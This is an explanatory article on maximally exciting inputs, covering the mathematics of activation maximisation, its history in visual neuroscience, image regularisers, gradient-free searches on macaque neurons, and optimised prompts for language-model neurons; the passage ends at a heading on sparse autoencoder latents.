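# Maximally exciting inputs: how they are made from trained neural networks, what they show, and how far to trust them

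## What a maximally exciting input is

A maximally exciting input (MEI) is an artificial image, text or other input that researchers compute to activate one unit of a trained neural network as strongly as possible. AI researchers use MEIs to describe what a unit has learned. Neuroscientists fit a network to a brain cell's recorded responses, then use MEIs computed from the network to describe what the cell responds to. In AI research, the computation is called activation maximisation, and the resulting picture is often called a feature visualisation. Neuroscientists tend to write "most exciting input", the term used in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most* (Walker, Sinz and colleagues, 2019), which computed such images for cells in the visual cortex of mice.

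### Units, responses and receptive fields

An artificial neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then usually applies a fixed function, called the nonlinearity, to the sum. This function might, for example, turn every negative number into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. In many networks that process images, a group of neurons called a channel shares one set of weights and applies it at different positions in the image.

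Here, a unit is one neuron or one channel of an artificial network, or a model output that stands for one recorded brain cell. For each input, a unit gives one number, called its response or activation. The input is also a list of numbers. For example, a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values.

Most units depend on only part of the input. A unit's receptive field is the part that can change its response. In an artificial network, the connections between units determine this field. A first-layer neuron whose filter is seven pixels wide has a receptive field of seven by seven pixels. Units in later layers combine many such patches, so their fields are larger. Spillmann (2014), in *Receptive Fields of Visual Neurons*, traces the term to Charles Sherrington, who used it for touch in 1906, and to Keffer Hartline, who around 1938 applied it to the small circle of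 a frog's retina where light could excite a single fibre of the optic nerve. Neuroscientists often also use the term for the pattern of excitation and inhibition inside that area, which is closer to what AI researchers call a filter.

### The formula, and a case small enough to solve by hand

Write f(x) for the unit's response to an input x, and C for the set of inputs that the researcher is willing to consider. The MEI is then

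x* = argmax f(x), subject to x being in C.

"Argmax" means the input at which f is largest, as opposed to the largest value itself.

A unit with two inputs, weights 3 and 4, no bias and no nonlinearity computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. If C contains every input whose length, √(x₁² + x₂²), is at most 1, then (1, 0) gives a response of 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and an even split between the two gives about 4.95. The MEI is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The response of a linear unit is the length of the weight vector (here 5) times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the input points in the same direction as the weights. The MEI of a linear unit is therefore a rescaled copy of its weights, so anyone who can see the weights doesn't need to compute it. Adding a strictly increasing nonlinearity would change the size of the response but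 not the MEI.

Without a limit on the input's length, there is no MEI. The input (6, 8) gives a response of 50, (60, 80) gives 500, and scaling the input up further keeps raising the response. The MEI also depends on the kind of limit. If each of the two numbers must instead lie between −1 and 1, the MEI is (1, 1), with a response of 7. An MEI is therefore always relative to a constraint, even for a unit this simple.

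### Why a deep network needs a search

Now suppose the network has a second layer. In the first layer, one neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂, another computes −3x₁ − 4x₂, and both turn negative sums into zero. A third neuron, in the second layer, adds their outputs. For inputs of length at most 1, this third neuron reaches its maximum of 5 at (0.6, 0.8) and at its negative, (−0.6, −0.8). The average of these two inputs, (0, 0), produces no response. The third neuron's weights are both 1 and apply to the outputs of the first two neurons, so they can't serve as a picture of the input.

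Real networks stack many such layers. A unit's gradient is the list of rates at which its response changes as each input number changes. In a linear unit the gradient equals the weights and is the same everywhere, but in a deep unit it varies from one input to the next. Walker, Sinz and colleagues checked this for the network they had fitted to mouse neurons, by computing the gradient at every image in their dataset. The gradients spread over several directions, whereas in a linear model they would all lie along a single line, so no one set of weights could summarise the unit.

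With no formula to fall back on, researchers search. They start from an image of random noise, compute the gradient of the response with respect to the pixels, move the image a small step in that direction, and repeat:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂f/∂x,

where ε is the size of the step. After each step they bring the image back within the constraint. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out how close this is to the way engineers train a network in the first place, except that the weights stay frozen and the input moves. The procedure climbs whatever hill it starts on. It can stop on a peak that is not the highest, and for large image networks it often ends in a fine-grained noise that means nothing to a human viewer, which is why practitioners add regularisers to steer it.

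### Two uses, and the extra question in one of them

In the first use, the network itself is the object of study, so f is the function researchers want to understand. For example, they may have trained a model to classify photographs and want to know what a unit in the middle of it does. They can confirm that the unit responds strongly to the finished MEI by feeding it back into the network and measuring the response, but how to interpret the picture remains an open question.

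In the second use, the network is an encoding model, which means it is fitted to predict recorded brain responses from the stimulus. Neuroscientists call a detailed one a digital twin. The experimenter shows an animal hundreds or thousands of images, records how strongly each cell responds to each image, and trains a network to predict those responses. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways of building such a model. Some groups use the internal layers of a network that others trained to recognise objects, while others train a network from scratch on the recordings alone. Both kinds of model are useful because an experimenter can record from a cell for only a limited time, and so can test only a limited number of images on it. The model can be tested on any number of images, and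 it provides a gradient, which a living cell does not.

The search finds the input that maximises the model's prediction, which may not be the input that most excites the real cell. The model learned from ordinary photographs, and an MEI can be out of distribution, that is, unlike anything in the training set. Deep networks do not reliably extrapolate that far, so Walker, Sinz and colleagues treat a model's MEI as a prediction that needs an experimental test. They tested theirs by showing the computed images to the same neurons, a procedure they named an inception loop.

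### Where the idea comes from

Physiologists were looking for the best stimulus long before they had models to compute it with. Kuffler (1953) shone small spots of light on the cat's retina and found that the receptive field of a single output cell has distinct subdivisions. Many of these cells fire to light in the centre of the field and fall quiet when light hits the surround. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tried the same spots on cells in the visual cortex and got almost no response for about a month. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes how in 1958, hours into one recording, they were sliding a glass slide with a black dot into the projector when the cell went off "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line was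 within a narrow range of orientations. For the cells they later called simple, the best stimulus was easy to predict from a map of the field, and a line at right angles to it had no effect, much as with a linear filter. Complex cells fired about equally to a correctly oriented line anywhere in the field, so they had no single best image. Later physiologists replaced hand-picked bars and spots with random noise, which gives a complete description of a cell on the assumption that the cell is linear (*A computational theory of visual receptive fields*), but many cortical cells are not.

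The computed version came from machine learning. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) stated the formula above with the length of the input held fixed, named the technique activation maximisation, and applied it to networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points per unit and were surprised that most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. Some patterns resembled digits and others resembled corners. The runs no longer agreed when the natural patches were enlarged from 12 by 12 pixels to 20 by 20, and the group suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017) later applied a similar method to an encoding model in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for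 images*. They trained a network on public recordings from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques shown 270 natural images, then altered noise images until the predicted firing rate of a chosen neuron reached a preset level. The results are not strictly MEIs, because the target levels ran from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the neuron's firing rates. Of the four cells displayed, one responded to a spot with a contrasting surround and one to a small striped patch, both familiar from textbooks. The images for the other two were diffuse textures with no obvious centre. It is uncertain how far to trust those textures, because the group did not show the synthesised images to the animals. In the 2019 journal version, *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, the correlation between predicted and measured firing rates averaged 0.49 across 355 neurons, though it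 was about 0.9 for the four displayed cells.

### Why not look at real examples?

An easier way to find out what excites a unit is to run a large collection of existing images or texts through the network and keep the ones that produce the highest responses. Finding these inputs, the unit's top natural examples, requires no gradient or constraint, and they are certain to be of a kind that occurs in the world.

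Erhan and colleagues started from this idea but left it because there was no clear way to decide how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and because it is hard to tell by eye which part of an image caused the response. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone cannot show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. They add that the most informative image may be missing from the collection. A computed input reduces the uncertainty about what caused the response because the search adds only what raises it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) say the main advantage of optimisation is that it separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany those causes. They also note that a dataset offers varied examples and a range of weak, middling and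 strong responses, while a search normally returns one extreme case.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues compared MEIs with natural images in their mouse model. For 150 units, they took 5,000 natural images not used in training, cropped each to the size and position of the unit's MEI, and matched the contrast. On average, only 1.6% of the images produced more than half of the MEI's response in the model, and 0.04%, or two images in 5,000, produced more than three quarters. The MEIs were expected to produce stronger responses in the model because the search had optimized for that, but the size of the gap suggests that strong stimuli are rare among ordinary photographs. The best natural patches still looked strikingly like the MEIs.

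Researchers disagree about what a finished MEI shows, and three views recur in the literature. The first is that it shows what the unit detects, without the clutter that surrounds the same feature in natural inputs. The second is that it shows behaviour that natural inputs do not produce, because the search can find ways of driving the unit that never arise in ordinary use. The third is that a single optimum is not enough to describe a unit that responds to many different things, so a set of inputs is needed. This third view underlies the work of Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) on batches of deliberately dissimilar images.

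## How the inputs are computed for images

The search for an MEI takes a few lines of code. Most of the techniques researchers have added since 2009 are meant to keep it from producing an image that looks like noise.

### Choosing the target

The target is one number calculated from the network's activations. If it is the activation of a single neuron, the search changes only the pixels in that neuron's receptive field. If it is a channel's activation averaged over all positions, the search can raise the average by repeating a pattern across the whole image. Olah and colleagues used the channel target for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute a long list of numbers for each patch, have no channels in this sense. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) instead takes the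 same entry from every patch's list and combines these numbers into one target. In an encoding model, the target is the predicted response of one recorded cell.

Classifiers offer a further choice. The last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ),

where aᵢ is the logit of class i and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 1. The first class then has a probability of 0.58. Raising its logit to 3 brings the probability to 0.79, but leaving it at 2 and pushing the other two down to −1 brings it to 0.91. A search for the highest probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes, without adding anything that belongs to the class of interest. Zhu and Cangelosi chose logits for this reason, and Olah and colleagues found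 that logits gave better-looking images.

There may be a duller explanation for the poor images. Nguyen and colleagues point to the gradient of the probability:

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ (∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x).

With 1,000 classes and a noise image, the factor pᵢ in front may be around 0.001, so the search hardly moves. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes that factor and keeps the comparison with the other classes. Nguyen and colleagues prefer this version, partly because a plain logit is not selective. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output too, because the two antelopes look alike. Olah and colleagues tried a closely related fix and saw no improvement. The results probably differ because Nguyen's group had already restricted the search to realistic images. Olah and colleagues also consider probabilities a sound target under that restriction.

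### The basic loop

In pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
choose a target f
x = random noise
repeat until f stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps:
    t = a small random shift, rotation or rescaling      (optional)
    g = gradient of f(t(x)) with respect to the pixels of x
    g = g with its fine detail weakened                  (optional)
    x = x + step_size * g
    x = x, slightly blurred                              (optional)
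    x = x, brought back within the limits on brightness and contrast
return x
```

Backpropagation computes the gradient. The software runs the image forward through the network to get f. It then works backwards one layer at a time to the pixels, using the chain rule to find how much f would change for a small change in each activation and, finally, each pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and one backward pass gives the slope for each.

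Researchers start from noise because it contains no recognisable structure that could steer the result. They stop when the response passes a chosen level, when it stops rising, or after a set number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps, and Olah and colleagues used 2,560, but neither number is the point at which the response truly peaks. Olah and colleagues report that their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially.

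### Why plain ascent produces noise

Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, without any of the optional steps. They got a high-frequency pattern, in which brightness changes over a distance of a pixel or two. CaffeNet classifies the pattern as a bell pepper, though no person would recognise one in it.

Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person notices little or no difference, but the network's output changes completely. People usually make them by gradient ascent, starting from a photograph instead of from noise. In a well-known case, small changes to a picture of a school bus made a network label it "ostrich".

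A common explanation is the number of pixels. Take a linear unit with 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and pixel values between 0 and 1. Moving every pixel by 0.01, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the response by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, and the change is too faint to see. Moving each pixel up or down at random by the same amount typically changes the response by only about 0.04, because the contributions mostly cancel. For small changes to the input, many deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

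Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect, and they form fine patterns partly because of how networks shrink the image as they process it. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across its input. With a stride of 2, the filter moves two pixels at a time, which halves the resolution. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows, but pixels 2 and 4 fall in only one. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of contributions from every window that contains it, so with equal weights the odd pixels receive twice as much as the even ones. In two dimensions the ratio reaches four, which produces a checkerboard pattern. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this mechanism and points out that it makes the network far more sensitive to some pixels than to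 their neighbours "for no good reason".

Max pooling has a similar effect. It replaces each small block of activations, often two by two, with the largest value in the block. On the backward pass, the position that held that value gets the whole gradient and the others get zero, whereas average pooling would split the gradient equally across the block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient lay at each spatial frequency in ResNet50, a standard classifier, and found that the high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained copy with random weights showed a similar trend, and the jumps shrank when they replaced max pooling with average pooling. Much of the fine pattern therefore comes from the network's architecture rather than from what it has learned.

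To test how much information the high frequencies carry, the same group removed them from the gradient and used the rest to predict how a small change to a photograph would change the output. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient. This gives some support for filtering the gradient, but the result may not hold for a thousand accumulated changes to noise, because the test covered only one small change to a photograph.

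Differentiation adds another kind of noise. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so taking a gradient multiplies the height of each ripple by its frequency. A ripple with a height of 0.01 and an ω of 1,000 barely affects the response, but its slope reaches 10, which can be far steeper than the broad trend underneath. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) proves a general version of this, and also that averaging over randomly perturbed copies of the input damps the ripples. "Frequency" here means how quickly the output varies as a pixel gets brighter or darker, not how fine the detail is across the image. The theorem helps explain why the gradient can differ so much between two nearly identical images, but it doesn't explain the checkerboards.

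### How each regulariser works

**Limits on norm and contrast.** The simplest limit is a cap on the image's length, which the program enforces by scaling the image back whenever a step makes it too long. A softer version shrinks the image by a small fraction λ at every step:

x(t+1) = (1 − λ) x(t) + ε · ∂f/∂x.

Neuroscientists usually fix the mean luminance (average brightness) and the root-mean-square (RMS) contrast, which is the standard deviation of the pixel values. Fixing the contrast also fixes the image's length as a vector once the mean is subtracted, because that length is √n times the RMS contrast for an image of n pixels. These limits prevent the search from increasing the response just by raising the contrast, but they do little about noise. For example, the pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 have the same mean and contrast, even though the first is the finest pattern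 possible and the second is a clean edge.

**Total variation and blurring.** Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 5 for the alternating row and 1 for the edge. The program subtracts a multiple of this penalty, R, from the target, so that each step follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂f/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x.

Blurring the image has much the same effect as a penalty, without needing a formula for one. Suppose the program replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. After one pass, the alternating row becomes a uniform 0.5 except near its ends, while the edge softens to 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1. Blurring after every step erases fine patterns before they can build up, while broad shapes accumulate. Because blurring also softens real edges, some researchers use a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar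 brightness and so keeps boundaries sharp.

**Random shifts, rotations and rescalings.** Before computing each gradient, the program moves the image by a few random pixels, turns it slightly or changes its size. Over many steps, the search increases the average of f over these versions. Shifting the alternating row by one pixel turns it into its opposite, so a change that raises the response at one alignment lowers it at the next, and the two effects cancel. A broad shape hardly changes under the same shift. Odena and colleagues found severe checkerboards in images made at one fixed alignment and much milder ones in images made at a new alignment for each step.

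Nguyen and colleagues put all of these regularisers into one framework. Let p(x) be the probability that an image x would occur as an ordinary picture, and p(y|x) the probability that the network assigns to the chosen class. Then a general step is

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise.

The ε₁ term moves the image towards the class, the ε₂ term moves it towards realism, and the noise adds variety. Plain ascent sets ε₂ to zero, which treats all images as equally likely. Shrinking the pixel values towards the average image at each step amounts to assuming that they follow a normal distribution around it. Blurring and penalising total variation imply better approximations of p(x), but they capture only how neighbouring pixels relate. When the class is bell pepper, for example, images made with these methods often contain several scattered fragments of a pepper but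 no whole one.

**Search in a generator's latent space.** The alternative is to learn what pictures look like. A generator is a second network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image, and the space of all possible codes is its latent space. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes a search that changes only the code. The gradient runs from the target unit back to the image, and from the image back through the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. If G(h) is the image that the generator makes from code h, the step becomes

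h(t+1) = h(t) + ε · ∂f(G(h))/∂h.

The generator's input code had 4,096 numbers. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one late layer of CaffeNet, and its training also rewarded realistic images. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the search can produce an object with a coherent outline more easily than speckle. Nguyen and colleagues also clipped the code and added a small penalty on its magnitude to keep it within the range the generator could handle. The resulting pictures look more natural than those from pixel-based methods, but it can be hard to tell whether a given feature comes from the unit or from the generator.

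### Preconditioning and the Fourier parameterisation

Blurring the gradient sounds like a variant of blurring the image, but mathematically it is a different operation. Suppose the program describes the image by a new set of numbers z, with x = Az for some fixed invertible matrix A, and climbs in z instead of in pixels. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the chain rule makes the gradient with respect to z equal to Aᵀg. A step of size ε in z therefore moves the image by

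ε · AAᵀg.

Changing the coordinates has the same effect as multiplying the pixel gradient g by the matrix AAᵀ, an operation called preconditioning. Because this matrix is invertible, AAᵀg is zero exactly where g is zero, so every peak of f stays where it was. Preconditioning changes the direction of each step and the speed of the search, and if f has many peaks, the search may end on a different one.

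The most common choice for A uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and orientations. The program stores the strength of each wave instead of the brightness of each pixel. In photographs, low frequencies have far more energy than high ones, so Olah and colleagues gave high-frequency waves a smaller scale. If A scales a high-frequency wave by a tenth as much as a low-frequency one, AAᵀ scales it by a hundredth as much, so it grows a hundred times more slowly for the same pixel gradient. Olah and colleagues treated colour similarly, replacing the red, green and blue values with combinations that vary independently in the training images.

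Their full method also used random transformations. At each of the 2,560 steps, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. It used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each number. Zhu and Cangelosi used a shorter version of this method on three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer. A later method, MACO, goes further by fixing the strength of each wave at its typical value in natural images, so the search can change only the waves' positions.

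Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. In theory, a long enough search would reach the same maxima with or without it, but in practice searches are stopped sooner. When the researchers switched off all other regularisers, preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

The theory can also fail when the image's length is limited. For the linear unit with weights 3 and 4, the MEI at length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), with a response of 5. If preconditioning slows the second input a hundredfold, each step moves the input in the direction (3, 0.04), and scaling the result back to length 1 gives roughly (1, 0.013), with a response of about 3.05. A linear unit has no peak at which the climb could stop, so the result depends on the route. The same problem can arise in any unit whose response keeps growing with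 contrast. One remedy is to include the rescaling in the target by maximising f(x/‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The best direction is then a true peak, and preconditioning does not move it.

### A complete recipe: MEIs for mouse neurons

Walker and Sinz combined several of these techniques. Their encoding model took greyscale images of 64 by 36 pixels.

1. They trained four copies of the model on the same recordings, each from different random initial weights.
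2. They started from an image of Gaussian white noise, in which every pixel is an independent random draw from a bell curve.
3. At each step they computed the gradient in all four copies and took the average. Patterns that the copies share survive averaging, while noise that is independent in each copy shrinks by half.
4. They passed the averaged gradient through a low-pass filter in the Fourier domain, which weakened the higher frequencies most. One parameter, α, set the strength of the filter.
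5. They added the filtered gradient to the image and blurred the image with a Gaussian filter. The blur became narrower as the search went on.
6. When the search had converged, they adjusted every image to the same mean luminance and RMS contrast, so that no image could excite a cell simply by being brighter or harsher.

The blur in step 5 starts wide and shrinks because high-frequency noise depends heavily on the starting image and does the most damage early in the search. The wide blur mostly limits the search to coarse shapes at first, and finer detail can enter as the blur narrows. With this procedure, runs from different noise images converged on the same MEI.

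The group set α to 0.1 after looking at the resulting images, so human judgement helped to decide how much fine detail the MEIs contain. They matched the contrast only after the search, so for a nonlinear cell the finished image may not be the best one at its new contrast. For comparison, they ran the same recipe on a linear version of the model. A linear unit's exact MEI is a copy of its weights, but the group describes the result as a "highly regularized" receptive field, as one would expect after so much filtering.

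For their comparison with cropped photographs, they also made a mask for each MEI. They marked the pixels that differed most from the average brightness, drew a convex outline around them and softened its edge. They then gradually shrank the outline until the model's response fell below 90% of its initial value.

### Searching without a gradient

Gradient-free search needs only a response to each image, so it can work directly with a living neuron. The experimenter shows a batch of images, records the neuron's response to each, uses the responses to design the next batch, and repeats. This avoids model error because the search doesn't use a fitted model of the neuron, but every evaluation requires showing an image to a live animal.

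Searching pixel by pixel is out of the question. Estimating the slope for 150,528 numbers by nudging them one at a time would take more than 150,000 presentations for a single step, and Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, put a typical experiment at between 100 and 10,000 images. They therefore searched the 4,096-number latent space of a generator. Their method, which they published in a journal the following year (*XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), uses a genetic algorithm that works on 20 codes at a time:

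1. The generator turns each code into an image, and the neuron's response to the image becomes the code's score.
2. Each code gets a weight that grows exponentially with its score. At the default setting, a code that scores one standard deviation above another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to become a parent.
3. To make a new code, the algorithm draws two parents according to these weights and takes each number at random from one of them.
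4. It then changes half of the numbers in the new code by small random amounts.

Xiao and Kreiman tested this on artificial units, which they treated as black boxes. In one example, 500 rounds (10,000 images) brought an output unit of CaffeNet to an activation of 72.42, while the best of 1.4 million natural images reached 40.55. Most of the gain came in the first 300 rounds. Searching in pixels worked poorly for most layers, but for units in CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, whose preferences are simpler, it worked as well as searching with the generators. Mixing the two parents made little difference, so most of the improvement comes from random change and selection.

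The same image can make a real neuron fire a different number of spikes each time. When Xiao and Kreiman added this kind of noise, all the methods did worse. Estimating the gradient from small differences in the responses to similar images was affected most and often failed, presumably because the noise was larger than those differences. The genetic algorithm did at least as well as both alternatives in every layer they tested.

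Later experiments have mostly used a different algorithm, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws new codes from a normal distribution, moves the centre of the distribution towards the codes with the highest scores, and stretches it along directions that have brought improvement. The covariance matrix, which records this stretching, has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a code of 4,096 numbers, far more than a few thousand responses can determine. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) warns that a badly estimated matrix can harm the search and proposes using the generator alone to work out in advance which directions change the image most. For the generator that most of these studies use, about 500 directions are enough.

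Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, ran more than 250 such searches in two macaques. Each search began with 30 random images and usually targeted the combined activity of several neighbouring cells. They counted a search as successful if the last images drove the target more strongly than the first. In the earliest visual areas, V1 and V2, 97% of searches succeeded in one animal and 91% in the other. In the inferotemporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects, 71% and 83% succeeded. Searches there also took longer, with a median of 16 to 18 rounds to reach half of the final gain, compared with 10 to 12 in V1 and V2. Improving on random images is a weak test, though. The synthetic images drove the target more strongly than pictures already known to drive it well in only 61% and 55% of the inferotemporal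 searches.

The search can find only images that the generator can produce, so the choice of generator matters as much here as it does with gradients. A more realistic generator is not always better. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a generator from 2016 because newer ones tend to add photographic detail that units in early and middle layers are unlikely to encode. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) tested how the choice of generator affects searches on living neurons by running two searches in parallel for the same site. One used DeePSim, an older generator that produces loose textures, and the other used BigGAN, which produces photorealistic objects. Each image appeared once, for a tenth of a second, and its score was the site's average firing rate shortly afterwards. A search counted as successful if firing rose significantly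 above its initial level.

| Brain area | DeePSim (textures) | BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate area | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

Every DeePSim search at the V1 sites succeeded, so these sites could respond to synthetic images. With BigGAN, the same algorithm found no image that raised their firing significantly. A failed search can therefore reflect the generator's limits rather than the neuron's.

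## Optimised text, and targets other than single units

A search can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but it cannot change one word gradually into another. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Gradient ascent could change those numbers, but the results would usually fall between the embeddings of real tokens and correspond to no text. Replacing them with the nearest real token can lose most of the activation. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

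### Swapping tokens

The usual solution is to let the gradient propose changes and then test them. Let g be the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing the token there should change the response by roughly

g · (w_new − w_old),

where w_old and w_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. One backward pass gives g at every position, so the program can score all 600,000 single-token swaps in a 12-token prompt at once.

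The scores can be badly wrong. Suppose g is (2, 1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0). A token at (1.1, 0.1) has a predicted gain of 0.3, and a token at (3, 2) has a predicted gain of 6. The second prediction is less reliable because that token is much further away, where the slope may be different. The program therefore samples from the swaps with the best scores, runs the model on each edited prompt and keeps the prompt that does best. Zou and colleagues introduced this procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023 for research on adversarial prompts.

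GCG usually returns gibberish, because nothing in it favours readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unlikely text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), maximises

f(t) − λ · CE(t),

where f(t) is the activation on prompt t and CE(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy. To compute the cross-entropy, the program takes the probability that a language model gave to each token after reading the ones before it, takes the negative logarithm, and averages over the prompt. For 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, the average is 3.7, which is what a prompt would score if every token had a probability of about one in forty. The group counted anything below 6 as within the range of ordinary text.

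The weight λ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency. For one neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, the search found "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", with an activation of 3.03 and a cross-entropy of 4.5. It also found "UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", with an activation of 3.62 and a cross-entropy of 9.0. At λ = 1, the readable prompt scores higher, at about −1.5 against −5.4. At λ = 0.1, the gibberish scores slightly higher, at about 2.7 against 2.6.

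No single λ suits every neuron, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, it makes 32 copies of every prompt, each with one token changed, then picks the best of the 256 candidates for each λ. Because the search easily gets stuck, every 30 rounds it throws away all but one prompt and rebuilds the set. The final prompts range from fluent ones that activate the neuron modestly to strange ones that activate it strongly.

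### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 most closely, running the search 60 times from different random prompts. The strongest results contained phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if", or the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple", and mixtures such as "example f.ie." that would be almost impossible to find in a corpus. The mixtures suggest that the neuron combines evidence from several phrases, which would be hard to tell from ordinary sentences that contain only one.

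The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best, so a researcher who ran the search once could have missed the pattern. The pattern also covers only part of the neuron's behaviour. Almost every prompt that produced an activation above 5 had to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5.

At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the neuron's 64 top natural examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The group also chose 350 random weighted sums of the activations in seven layers and tried to maximise each one. Optimised prompts beat the best passages from 100 million tokens of text when there was no limit on cross-entropy. With a limit of 6, the natural passages did slightly better, so the advantage of optimisation in this test came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

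Optimisation can still take less compute than scanning a corpus. One run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, whereas a scan needs a large fixed amount of compute and makes sense mainly when researchers can use it for thousands of units.

### Why the target is often a direction

EPO's prompts also activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 more strongly than the best natural example did, but they had little in common. Some contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", others contained numbered list items, and the word "depending" had a strong effect. Many neurons in language and image models respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A better search would not fix this, because such a neuron has no single subject.

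A weighted sum of neurons may respond to a single feature even when the individual neurons respond to several. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a cat in the picture adds (1, 1) to their activations while a car adds (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both, so its MEI could show a cat, a car or a mixture. The first activation minus the second is 0 for a cat and 2 for a car. The weights (1, −1) define a direction in activation space, and the methods that compute an MEI for a neuron also work for a direction. Real networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, and each direction also responds somewhat to other features.

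A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a set of hidden values, usually many more than the layer has neurons, while a penalty keeps most of those values at or near zero. Each hidden value, called a latent, corresponds to a direction in activation space and tends to respond to a narrower range of things than a neuron does. In the simplest version, training minimises

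‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where a is the list of activations, â is the reconstruction and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values.

An SAE finds its directions without a concept specified in advance, whereas a concept vector starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, such as "car". The researcher trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate activations for pictures with cars from those for pictures without, and uses the probe's weights as the direction.

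Neurons may still be useful targets. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that the circuits behind a language model's behaviour involve relatively few neurons, so some analyses may not need an SAE.

### Prompts for SAE latents

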